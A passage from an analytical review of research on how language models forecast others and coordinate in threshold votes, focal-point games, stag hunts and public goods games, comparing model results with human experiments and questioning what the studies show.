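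The order of the options may also have affected the votes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured order effects in matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to be unpredictable. With no order effect, a model would pick the first-listed option 50% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked it 67% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each picked it 61% of the time. The effect may be weaker when a model has a strong reason to prefer one option, but a single poll can't rule it out.

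When Opper swapped the colours, making red the risky button, Claude Opus 4.7 switched to red. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 chose blue, now the safe option. Claude evidently based its choice on the rules of the vote rather than a preference for blue.

Describing the vote differently had a larger effect. In one version from Opper, the red button guarantees life and the blue button kills everyone who presses it unless at least half of humanity does. The consequences are nearly the same as in the original, but all the models, including Claude Opus 4.7, chose red. This could be sensible for a voter who cares about everyone, since they should expect fewer people to press blue when the description makes it sound like suicide. But Claude may also have reacted to the description itself, without considering how others would react.

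### What models expected others to do

Some models predicted other people's choices when explaining their votes, but none gave a specific share. In the first large panel, Hermes 4 405B called a blue majority "the most likely outcome", and Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that blue would probably exceed 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that millions of people would press red out of fear or distrust, and referred to "humanity's predictable coordination failure". The surveys favour the prediction of a blue majority, though they recorded hypothetical choices, and YouGov surveyed only Americans.

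Many models didn't forecast how others would vote. Those that pressed red usually argued that red is dominant, an argument that requires no forecast. DeepSeek V4 Flash pressed blue and noted that the question was about its own choice, not its prediction of others. A model's vote therefore doesn't show whether it is optimistic or pessimistic about what others will choose.

Some models based their votes on a misreading of the rules. At least four of the 25 blue voters in the first panel, including Sonar Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote that pressing red, which is always safe, could be fatal if blue won.

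Six of the 24 red voters in the first panel observed that if everyone presses red, everyone survives. That outcome would take almost perfect agreement, since 80 million people die if 1% of eight billion press blue. GPT-5 made this point when it voted for blue, arguing that a blue majority saves everyone even if nearly half the world presses red.

GPT-5 also argued that its choice was correlated with those of others, so pressing blue made a blue majority more likely. The same evidential reasoning can justify cooperating with a copy of oneself, but the other voters here are billions of people. The argument works only if their choices tend to match GPT-5's, and GPT-5 itself pressed red in the second panel.

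Stated forecasts may also just justify a vote the model has already chosen. GPT-5.2 pressed blue in the first panel, hoping enough others would too. In the second, it pressed red and predicted that many people would reason as it did, which would make a blue majority less likely. A model with a settled view of how people vote shouldn't change it between two nearly identical questions. It would be better to ask the model what share of people will press blue in a separate prompt, before it votes.

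A model might predict the result correctly only because the poll was in its training data or search results. In one of Opper's smaller panels, Claude Opus 4.7's stated reason for voting blue was that surveys of "this exact thought experiment" consistently find a blue majority. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, cited sources for its red vote in the second panel. Published discussions also include predictions of a red majority, which one post in the forum thread *Red button or blue button dilemma* took as given. A new threshold vote with different numbers and an unfamiliar story would better test whether models can predict people's choices.

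No published test appears to score models' predictions of the blue share. Opper came close by asking 50 models how they would present the dilemma to a group, with options that included describing red as genocide. Choosing well requires predicting how people will react, but the models picked a description rather than estimating a share.

A British by-election suggests how large the errors in such a forecast could be. In the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield*, researchers gave six models the same briefing and had them cast simulated ballots for the same 42,265 synthetic voters, based on census data. The models gave the party Reform UK between 38.5% and 80.5% of the vote, but it got 34.5%. Errors of this size could easily change which button is the better choice, although voting in place of thousands of simulated people is a different task from estimating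 a share directly.

### Longer reasoning and the safe choice

Agarwal noticed that models tend to choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length. Models trained heavily on formal problems also tend to choose red, often because it is the dominant strategy. He suggests that training on human text and human approval teaches models cooperative habits, while training on maths and code teaches them to set aside the story and find the optimal move. He cautions that the results aren't conclusive, because small changes in the prompt can change the answers.

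The votes at Opper fit this pattern only loosely. In the first panel, Sonar Pro pressed blue and Sonar Reasoning Pro pressed red, but in the second both pressed red. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, pressed blue after wrongly assuming that red-pressers survive only if blue fails. Arcee Trinity Thinking also pressed blue. These are single answers from different models, so they can't show how longer reasoning affects any one model's vote.

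More systematic evidence comes from a public goods game without a threshold. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before contributing, each agent also chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other.

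The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases, but none of the conventional models ever gave that little. People in the experiment the game was based on gave 18.3 tokens on average.

Within a single model, however, more reasoning increased contributions. The average for o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At high effort, though, agents gave very little about 30% of the time, which they never did at medium effort. The gap between the two types of model may therefore come from how developers trained them rather than how long they reason before each choice. Training can change how a model approaches such games. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, training on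 prisoner's dilemmas against a twin made a model more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion.

These results do not show that longer reasoning makes models more pessimistic about others. Whatever they expect others to do, a selfish player has reason to press red, or to keep their tokens when nobody can punish or reward the choice. Longer reasoning may simply help models see this, or make them more likely to act on it. A one-shot stag hunt would be a better test, because the best choice depends on what others do. If a model chose Hare more often after longer reasoning, it would probably have become either more pessimistic or more cautious. Asking separately for its forecast would help show which.

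## Focal points without communication

In a pure coordination game, players win by making the same choice, but the payoffs don't favor any particular choice. For example, if two people win a prize for separately naming the same day of the week, all seven days are equally good, and each person has to forecast which day will stand out to the other. The game shows how players forecast each other when they can't use the payoffs to do so. In a stag hunt, by contrast, players can start from the payoffs when forecasting what others will do, and they have a safe option.

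### Picking, guessing and coordinating

The students who told Schelling they would wait at Grand Central Terminal at noon were trying to name a place that a stranger with the same problem would also think of, rather than their favourite place. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguish between primary and secondary salience. An option has primary salience if it attracts people who aren't thinking about anyone else, and secondary salience for players who expect others to follow primary salience and want to match them.

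Suppose someone likes Thursdays because they play football then. If we ask them to pick a day, they say Thursday. If we pay them to guess which day a stranger picked, they might say Saturday. If we pay both people for naming the same day, the first person might say Saturday again, or might choose Monday because it comes first in the week.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2008) tested two theories of how people coordinate without communicating. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k reasoning, players coordinate because they share beliefs about what others are drawn to before reflecting. People trying to coordinate should then answer much like people guessing what others would pick. In team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would work well if both followed it. Given four glamorous cities and one dull town, two team reasoners might both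 choose the town because it is the odd one out, even though neither would pick it, or expect a stranger to pick it, when not trying to coordinate.

### The coordination index

Researchers usually measure success with Mehta and colleagues' coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If m₁ of n players choose the first option, m₂ the second, and so on, the index is the sum of m(m − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1).

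Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of people, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 chose the same time, so the index is 36 / 90 = 0.4. If everyone chose at random, we would expect 0.2. The normalised index multiplies the index by the number of options, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2. Random choice then scores about 1 however many options there are, and perfect agreement with five options scores 5.

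The index measures agreement within a group, not the accuracy of anyone's forecast. If ten people all guess that strangers picked Saturday night, their index is at its maximum, even if every stranger picked Friday lunchtime. Two groups can also each reach the maximum while giving different answers from each other.

### Models in Amsterdam and Nottingham

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with people. The researchers gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions per city. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders, under three instructions. Under "pick", the model earned points whatever it chose. Under "guess", it earned points for naming another model's choice. Under "coordinate",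 both models earned points if their choices matched.

The main analysis pooled seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models agreed with each other more than people did when told to "pick", but the gap was smaller when they were told to guess or coordinate. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when guessing or coordinating.

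The separate results for two model families look somewhat different. The table gives the average normalised index for three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, each with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

| Questions and players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
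| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The weakness in Nottingham mostly disappears within a model family. Llama did better than people when coordinating, and Qwen did about as well. These averages don't support Aharon and colleagues' statement that people still beat models from a single family there. Some of the weakness in the pooled results may therefore come from different options being salient to different developers' models.

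The models' high scores under "pick" are less impressive than they look, because repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same person again and again than asking fifty people with different tastes. People adjusted well. Their index was close to random when they picked, and it rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they tried to coordinate. The models' index rose by only 0.15 to 0.29, and Llama's fell when it had to guess.

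Models and people can favor different answers to the same question. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were guessing or coordinating mostly chose Florida, which is famous for its beaches and theme parks. Models tended to choose the first place listed, which doesn't help them coordinate when the order varies. When Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The models' index under "coordinate" was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario and a person choosing Florida would still get nothing.

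The prizes in another question were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, but these were only labels, since every option was worth the same number of points. People who were coordinating overwhelmingly chose money and had an index of 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and had an index of 2.71, slightly below their 2.80 when they were just picking.

To look for a general pattern, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by features that can make an option stand out, such as being unique, central or extreme. On the Nottingham questions, the choices of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, concentrated on central options, while people drew on a wider range of features. This may explain some of the gap, but the evidence is limited to one model's answers, as classified by another model.

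### More reasoning and a hint about culture

Asking GPT-oss to reason for longer didn't improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger version often wrote an elaborate rationale and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a shuffled list. Longer reasoning can also produce more reasons to choose an obscure option. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, a stranger is more likely to think of 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With a prompt about Nottingham and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league.

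A prompt about culture helped much more. It told the model that it was in or from Nottingham, or that its partner was, and asked it to choose what a person from there would like. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or surpassed people's level of agreement in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they almost always chose Saturday night, as people did when coordinating, and their index rose to 4.74.

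The prompt may have raised the index without making the models better at predicting a partner. Under "guess" and "coordinate", it also replaced the other language model with a person from Nottingham, so it changed two things at once. The index for times of the week was almost as high under "pick", at 4.67, where there was no partner to predict. Across the Nottingham questions, the prompt raised Qwen's index by 0.48 under "pick" and by only 0.17 under "coordinate". It seems to have made certain answers more likely, whether or not the task was to match a partner.

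A fairer test of forecasts about people compares models' answers with people's rather than with other models'. Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's and compared agreement in the mixed group with agreement among people alone. With the ordinary "coordinate" prompt, adding the model's answers lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the reductions were smaller, at 0.09 and 0.49, but the mixed groups still coordinated less well than people alone.

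### Open-ended answers

Matching is easier when agents choose from five options than when they can give any answer. In an informal online test, five reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) answered 75 short prompts such as "A capital in Europe" and earned a point for each other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 matched an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt, and the rest averaged between 1.64 and 1.71.

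Together the models earned 644 of a possible 1,500 points, a coordination index of 0.43. That is a high rate of agreement, because random answers would almost never match. The models did well on concrete prompts, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. But they didn't all agree on an island, a moon or an AI model. The test had no human players for comparison, and the models never answered the same prompts without being asked to match.

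### Assuming a convention that doesn't exist

Sometimes no option stands out, and a good player has to notice that. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work together without having agreed on anything or practised together. Its game Cat & Dog resembles a stag hunt because it has a risky option that relies on the partner and a safe one that doesn't.

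Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, for free. She can also give up 5 to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5 if Bob then names the animal he sees. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The light would be a perfect signal if both players knew what it meant, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions.

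If Bob guesses, and reads the signal as Alice intends with probability p, the average payoff from signalling is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is at least 5 only when p is at least 3/4, the same cut-off belief as in a two-player stag hunt where Hare yields 3. With no shared convention, p is 1/2 and the average payoff from signalling is 0.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that it had no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then used the light to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was that the light meant a dog. Some models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored −0.75 on average and failed in 53% of games.

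Signalling doesn't prove that a model's forecast was above 3/4, because the agents were also strongly averse to a certain loss of 5. Hayler and colleagues caution that their experiments can't distinguish poor reasoning about the partner from a failure to notice that no convention existed.

GPT-5.2 did worse when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. This information could have solved the problem for a model that always gives the light the same meaning, since it could rely on its copy to do the same. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself this way even without being told that its partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it shared such a convention with its copy, but it didn't have one.

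Longer reasoning had mixed effects here. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because more reasoning made it likelier to imagine a shared convention. Newer and larger models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, though to very different degrees:

| How often Alice removed the wall | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
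| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

This doesn't contradict the results from Amsterdam and Nottingham. Most of those questions had a focal point, and extra reasoning could lead a model away from it. Cat & Dog has no focal point, and the task is to realise this.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better than extra reasoning. With it, every pairing of four models from different developers scored exactly 5. But the instruction lowered earnings for two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in a ten-round version, where players had time to establish a convention. The pair earned 95.8 without the instruction. With it, they took the safe option every time and earned only 50.

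### Shared habits or reasoning about others

Models learn from much of the same text, so they may give matching answers without reasoning about each other. A critic raised this objection to the test with 75 prompts. The experimenter replied with an excerpt from Claude's reasoning, in which Claude tried to predict what other AI models would converge on and looked for a "Schelling point", a term that wasn't in the prompt.

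The excerpt shows that Claude understood the task, but not that this changed its answer. Claude might have named the same island if the prompt had simply asked for one. Aharon and colleagues made this comparison using a "pick" instruction, and their results favour the objection, since most of the models' agreement was present even when they weren't trying to coordinate.

However, this is not conclusive. A model can predict a copy's answer from its own first inclination, so a model that reasoned perfectly about a copy would often give the same answer under "pick" and "coordinate", just as a model that didn't reason about its partner would.

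A similar dispute concerns the naming game, in which randomly paired agents repeatedly try to choose the same word and a whole population can come to use the same one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that recognising the game doesn't determine which word a model should choose, because the words are equally good. They also found that groups came to favour certain words even when individual agents had shown no preference, and that a small committed minority could make a group switch from its established word.

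These are good reasons to doubt that the models were following a memorised script. But an agent can adapt to words from earlier rounds without knowing what its partner is thinking. The reply is therefore stronger evidence that the models learn from experience than that they reason about a stranger in a single round.

An experiment can separate habit from forecasting only if the two lead to different answers. Suppose a model usually picks Friday lunchtime from the five times of the week, while its partners, whose picks are already on record, usually pick Saturday night. The experimenter describes the partners without suggesting an answer and asks the model, in a separate prompt, what share of them picked each option. The model then plays one game in which it wins by matching a partner and another in which it wins by choosing a different option. Each player sees the list in a new random order,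 so no player can rely on position.

A model that chooses by habit will pick Friday both when it has to match its partners and when it has to differ from them. A model that simply shifts toward Saturday after reading about its partners will pick Saturday in both games. Only a model that uses a forecast will pick Saturday to match and avoid it to differ. The stated shares would also show whether the forecast was accurate, which the coordination index can't. Some models would probably pass this test, since models change their guesses for different opponents in the beauty contest.

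### From matching answers to meeting thresholds

The payoff-dominant outcome of a threshold game might serve as a focal point, but another option may stand out more. Hayler and colleagues tested this conflict in a simpler game, in which agents had to choose the same lever as their partner. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than any other, and another had a "big red arrow" pointing at it. If the lever with the arrow pays 1, a player should choose the 1.01 lever whenever the partner is at least 49.8% likely to do the same, so the choice depends far more on the player's forecast of the partner than on the extra payoff.

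Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher payoff across this and a related game, and the others switched between the two. So the payoff-dominant outcome wasn't reliably focal, at least when it was better by only 1%. It may stand out much more in a stag hunt where joint Stag pays twice as much as Hare. A stag hunt also has a safe option, which the lever game lacks, so the result is weak evidence of how often these models would choose Stag.

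Focal points could also help a group decide who contributes to a threshold public good, since each player would rather leave it to the others. Aharon and colleagues tested a two-player game with a similar conflict. Each player separately assigned discs on a board to themselves or to the other player. A disc earned its value only if both assigned it to the same player; otherwise, both lost a fifth of its value. A program that followed the natural rule of giving each disc to the nearer player earned 65.6 points in total with human partners, compared with 60.8 for a language model with a human partner and 51.5 for two people. Models can therefore divide roles fairly well when the layout suggests how, but this game had only two players and no threshold.

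These studies leave other possible links untested. An equal split, such as 20 units each in the collective-risk dilemma, could be focal when players must reach a total together, and so could a round number. The word "cooperate" could make Stag focal, but neither Aharon and colleagues nor Hayler and colleagues ran a stag hunt with different names for the options. Names can matter, since GPT models in Cat & Dog removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light than when they were a light switched on or off.

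A small effect from an action's name could change a model's choice when its forecast is near the cut-off belief. Suppose that calling Stag "cooperate" raises a model's forecast for each of four other players from 0.35 to 0.45. In the five-player hunt that needs three cooperators, the cut-off is 0.39, so the model should switch from Hare to Stag. If the hunt needs four, the cut-off is 0.61 and the model should choose Hare either way.

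We also can't infer much about larger groups from a coordination index for pairs until we know the threshold. Suppose players choose independently, with 60% choosing one option and 20% choosing each of two others. Two players match 44% of the time. In a group of five, at least three choose the same option 80% of the time, but all five do so only 8% of the time. A focal point that looks fairly weak in pairs can therefore be enough for a project that needs a bare majority, but rarely enough for one that needs everyone.

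## Revising the forecast after seeing others act

A player who has seen others act can use those choices to predict what the others will do next. Most studies of whether language models do this well judge it by the models' own choices. Only one of the studies below reports how often the models' stated predictions were right, and it didn't use a threshold game.

### How far one choice should move a forecast

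A simple way to update a forecast is to treat the old one as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. This number is the prior strength, and the old forecast is the prior. The new forecast is

(prior strength × prior + Stags observed) / (prior strength + players observed).

In the five-player stag hunt that needs three hunters, the cut-off belief is 0.39. For a player who starts with a forecast of 0.5 and a prior strength of 2, Stag has a 69% chance of success and an expected payoff of 2.75, compared with 2 for Hare. If the player then sees one other hunter choose Hare, the forecast falls to (2 × 0.5 + 0) / (2 + 1) = 0.33, below the cut-off. Stag's expected payoff drops to 1.63, so the player should switch to Hare.

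A player with more confidence in the prior would need more evidence. With a prior strength of 6, one Hare choice lowers the forecast only to 0.43, and a second lowers it to 0.375.

This formula follows from Bayes' rule, given a suitable starting belief, if the others all choose Stag independently with the same fixed but unknown probability. With language models, the choices may not be independent and the probability may not stay fixed. If the others are copies that always choose alike, seeing one choose Hare is enough to know that they all did. If the others are also revising their forecasts, their past choices may not predict their next ones well.

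### Stag hunts with reversed choices

Liu and colleagues tested how models respond to each other's choices in stag hunts of up to four rounds. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models. The agents chose one after another, and each could see the earlier choices and the reasons given for them.

The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. If one of these "corrupted" agents chose Stag, the others saw Hare, along with a new reason for choosing it. The reversed choice also counted towards the result of the hunt. The researchers recorded the original choices, so they could calculate whether each hunt would have succeeded without the final reversal.

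In the five-player hunt that needs three players to succeed, the success rate fell as the share of corrupted agents rose from one in five to four in five. It fell from 97% to 78% judged by the agents' original choices, and from 97% to 12% judged by the choices that determined the outcome.

The reversals themselves cause most of this collapse. If all five agents choose Stag, reversing two choices still leaves three Stags, enough for the hunt to succeed. Reversing four leaves only one, so the hunt fails. With four corrupted agents, a hunt can succeed only if at least two of those four originally chose Hare.

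The smaller fall, from 97% to 78%, suggests that the agents also became somewhat less willing to choose Stag. We can't infer from it how they would have behaved without corruption, because they made their original choices after seeing reversed ones. The five-player games also had no matching condition without corruption.

Honest agents were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when the visible share of Stags was 10 percentage points higher, but they would have earned more by responding more strongly. They averaged 1.70 points when three of the five agents were corrupted and 1.44 when four were, but they could have earned 2 by always choosing Hare. Working out that the others had wanted Stag wouldn't have helped them, because the reversed choices were the ones that counted.

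There are some excuses for the agents. They had little time to learn, and their instructions were to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, which favours Stag. Choosing Stag after seeing a Hare can also be sensible when players move in turn. Suppose the first two players choose Hare. If the third chooses Stag, the fourth and fifth can still complete the hunt, and both do better by joining. A third player who expects them to see this should choose Stag, although the formula above would give a forecast of 0.25 and recommend Hare. (This reasoning fails if the simulator is going to reverse a later player's choice, but the agents didn't know that it might.)

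### An estimate that the models never stated

Liu and colleagues also compared the agents' choices with three rules for estimating how likely the others were to choose Stag. The first used the share of Stags visible in the current round. The second used the formula above, with a prior strength of 2, and carried part of each round's estimate into the next. The third also gave more weight to agents whose past choices had matched the group's result. Each rule predicted Stag when its estimate reached the cut-off belief.

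The three rules matched 83%, 85% and 85% of 2,852 choices by honest agents. The best rule matched 96% of GPT-5.2's choices, but no rule matched more than 62% of the choices made by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

The researchers reconstructed these estimates. The agents gave a choice, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason, but never a forecast of the others' choices. An agent could match a rule's predictions by copying the majority, or by choosing Stag almost every time in groups where Stag was common. Liu and colleagues compared the three rules with each other, but not with a rule that always predicts Stag. They note that a match doesn't show that a model keeps or updates such an estimate.

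### Seeing more of the others can make a group do worse

In a threshold public goods game, a player can be wrong to copy what others did even after observing them correctly. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, play such a game for 20 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a project. Once total contributions reached a hidden threshold of 800, the project paid each agent 40 tokens in every remaining round. After each round, the agents learned how many tokens the group still needed.

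The researchers also added links that each let one agent see what another had contributed. They varied the number of links from 0 to 90, which was enough for every agent to see every other. The table shows the group's average total earnings, with later rounds counting for slightly less.

| Links between agents | Group earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628 |
| 40 | 3,057 |
| 70 | 3,572 |
| 90 | 2,793 |

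Groups did best with no links and worst with all of them. If we count the tokens that agents keep, a group that never contributed would earn about 2,566 on this scale, only slightly less than groups with full visibility earned. Performance did not decline steadily as links were added, and results varied widely between runs with intermediate numbers of links.

Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents copying each other's low contributions. An agent tended to contribute about 0.49 tokens more when the agents it could see had contributed one more token on average in the previous round, and 0.10 tokens more when the agents it couldn't see had done so.

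A player who used these observations to forecast wouldn't simply copy them. Low contributions by others can even be a reason to give more, because an extra contribution may make the payments come sooner.

Earnings also depended on how the links were arranged. With 40 links, groups earned 3,567 when a few agents were connected to many others, but 3,110 when the agents formed two clusters with few links between them. The researchers suggest that low contributions became entrenched within each cluster.

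Copying did no such damage in their stag hunt, where Stag paid 20 if all ten agents chose it and Hare always paid 12. Stag was the better choice only if an agent expected each of the others to choose it with a probability of about 0.94. Groups without links still earned 81% of the maximum, and those with every link earned 94%, though the overall trend with the number of links wasn't statistically significant. The agents may have been very optimistic, but they had also read in their prompt that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on Stag.

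### Groups that keep overcorrecting

People are often better than models at learning when not to change their choice. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) reports evidence of this from a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target. Players don't see each other's numbers. In some games they learn how far the total was from the target, and in others only whether it was too high or too low.

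Players in this game must work out how much to contribute without knowing what the others will do, as they would in a threshold game. It differs from a threshold game because overshooting the target is as bad as falling short. Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too low. If each expects the other two to repeat their contributions, each adds 30, and the next total is 60 too high. They hit the target if each instead expects the others to share the correction equally and adds 10.

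The researchers gave models the same targets and group sizes as in an earlier experiment with people. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds per game when players knew the size of the error and models reasoned step by step. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
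| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

When small groups learned only the direction of the error, all the models that reasoned step by step needed fewer rounds than people. But people made much better use of the exact error than the models did. Learning it cut the human average in small groups from 9.3 rounds to 4.3.

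When a total was off by 10, human groups corrected it by about 7.7 on average and model groups by about 13.9, so people tended to approach the target from one side while models tended to overshoot it. People also improved with practice. With each successive game of the same type, they needed 0.57 fewer rounds when they knew the exact error and 0.91 fewer when they knew only its direction. Most models improved little or not at all, and Gemini got worse in one condition.

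Some people made the task easier by not changing their numbers, which left fewer changing numbers for everyone else to predict. In the largest groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, compared with 4% in the smallest. No model agent did this, and many changed their number in every round. Mixing different models in a group didn't solve the problem.

Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, by rewarding it when it kept its number and gave a coherent reason. During training, it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups often solved the most games with versions that fell between these two extremes. The total swings around the target if every player changes, and the group can't correct its error if nobody does.

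### Learning how one opponent thinks

Models can do much better against a single opponent that follows a fixed rule. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in two games against computer opponents.

One game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with 40 rounds against each opponent. The simplest opponent didn't reason about the player's thinking, and the other two reasoned one or two steps further. To win consistently, a player had to reason exactly one step beyond the opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while scores for people and DeepSeek fell.

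Sohail and colleagues also estimated, from the players' choices, how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning. GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three opponents. People and DeepSeek adapted well to the simplest, only partly to the next, and not to the most sophisticated. As in the stag hunts, these beliefs are inferred. The researchers excluded nearly half the rounds from this part of the analysis because they showed no clear belief.

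The comparison favours the models because their prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. These differences may explain part of GPT-5's advantage.

In the other game, a player had to avoid being predictable to an opponent that tracked past choices. Sohail and colleagues tested three models both with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked them to predict the opponent's move before choosing.

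| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

All three models earned more when prompted to make a prediction first, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better predictive reasoning. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were below chance, so accurate forecasts can't explain those two models' gains. A simpler explanation is that the prompt made them less repetitive. DeepSeek changed its choice in 39% of rounds with the prompt, compared with 0.4% without it.

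*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a repeated game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite instead of taking turns, but coordination improved when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing. An experimenter who finds that this prompt helps in a stag hunt should still check whether the predictions are correct.

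### When partners reason to different depths

In a game where players must make different choices, two players who reason equally deeply can keep making the same choice. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* with pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 15 rounds, both agents chose A or B. Each earned 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched.

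Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An agent at depth 0 assumes that its partner will choose A again, so it switches to B. An agent at depth 1 expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A. An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two agents at depth 0 therefore both switch and keep failing, and two at depth 1 keep failing because both stay. An agent at depth 0 succeeds with one at depth 1, since the first switches and the second stays. When agents could see only the previous round, pairs whose depths differed by exactly one earned the maximum of 75 points each, and all other pairs earned 0.

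Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that estimated its partner's depth. It predicted what an agent at each of the three depths would do, tracked which predictions came true, and responded to the depth whose predictions had been most accurate. It earned 75 points with partners at depths 0 and 2 and 70 with partners at depth 1.

Two of these adaptive agents earned nothing when paired with each other. They kept revising their estimates in the same way, so they kept making the same choice. In another version, the agent picked a depth at random, giving more weight to depths with better records. Two of these agents earned about 68 points each, because the randomness let them make different choices.

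Reasoning depth matters less when more combinations of choices work. With three options instead of two, an agent could succeed with either of the options its partner didn't choose. When the researchers also made the agents' answers more random, pairs with unsuitable depths earned between 41 and 66 points.

In threshold games, whether it matters that players reason to different depths depends on whether they need to take different roles. In the five-player stag hunt that needs three, if level 0 tosses a coin, players at every higher level choose Stag, so differences among them do no harm. In the public goods game with five players, a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, level-1 players contribute and level-2 players don't. A group of three level-1 and two level-2 players would therefore meet the threshold exactly, but a group of only one of these types can't.

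### What the convergence theorem proves

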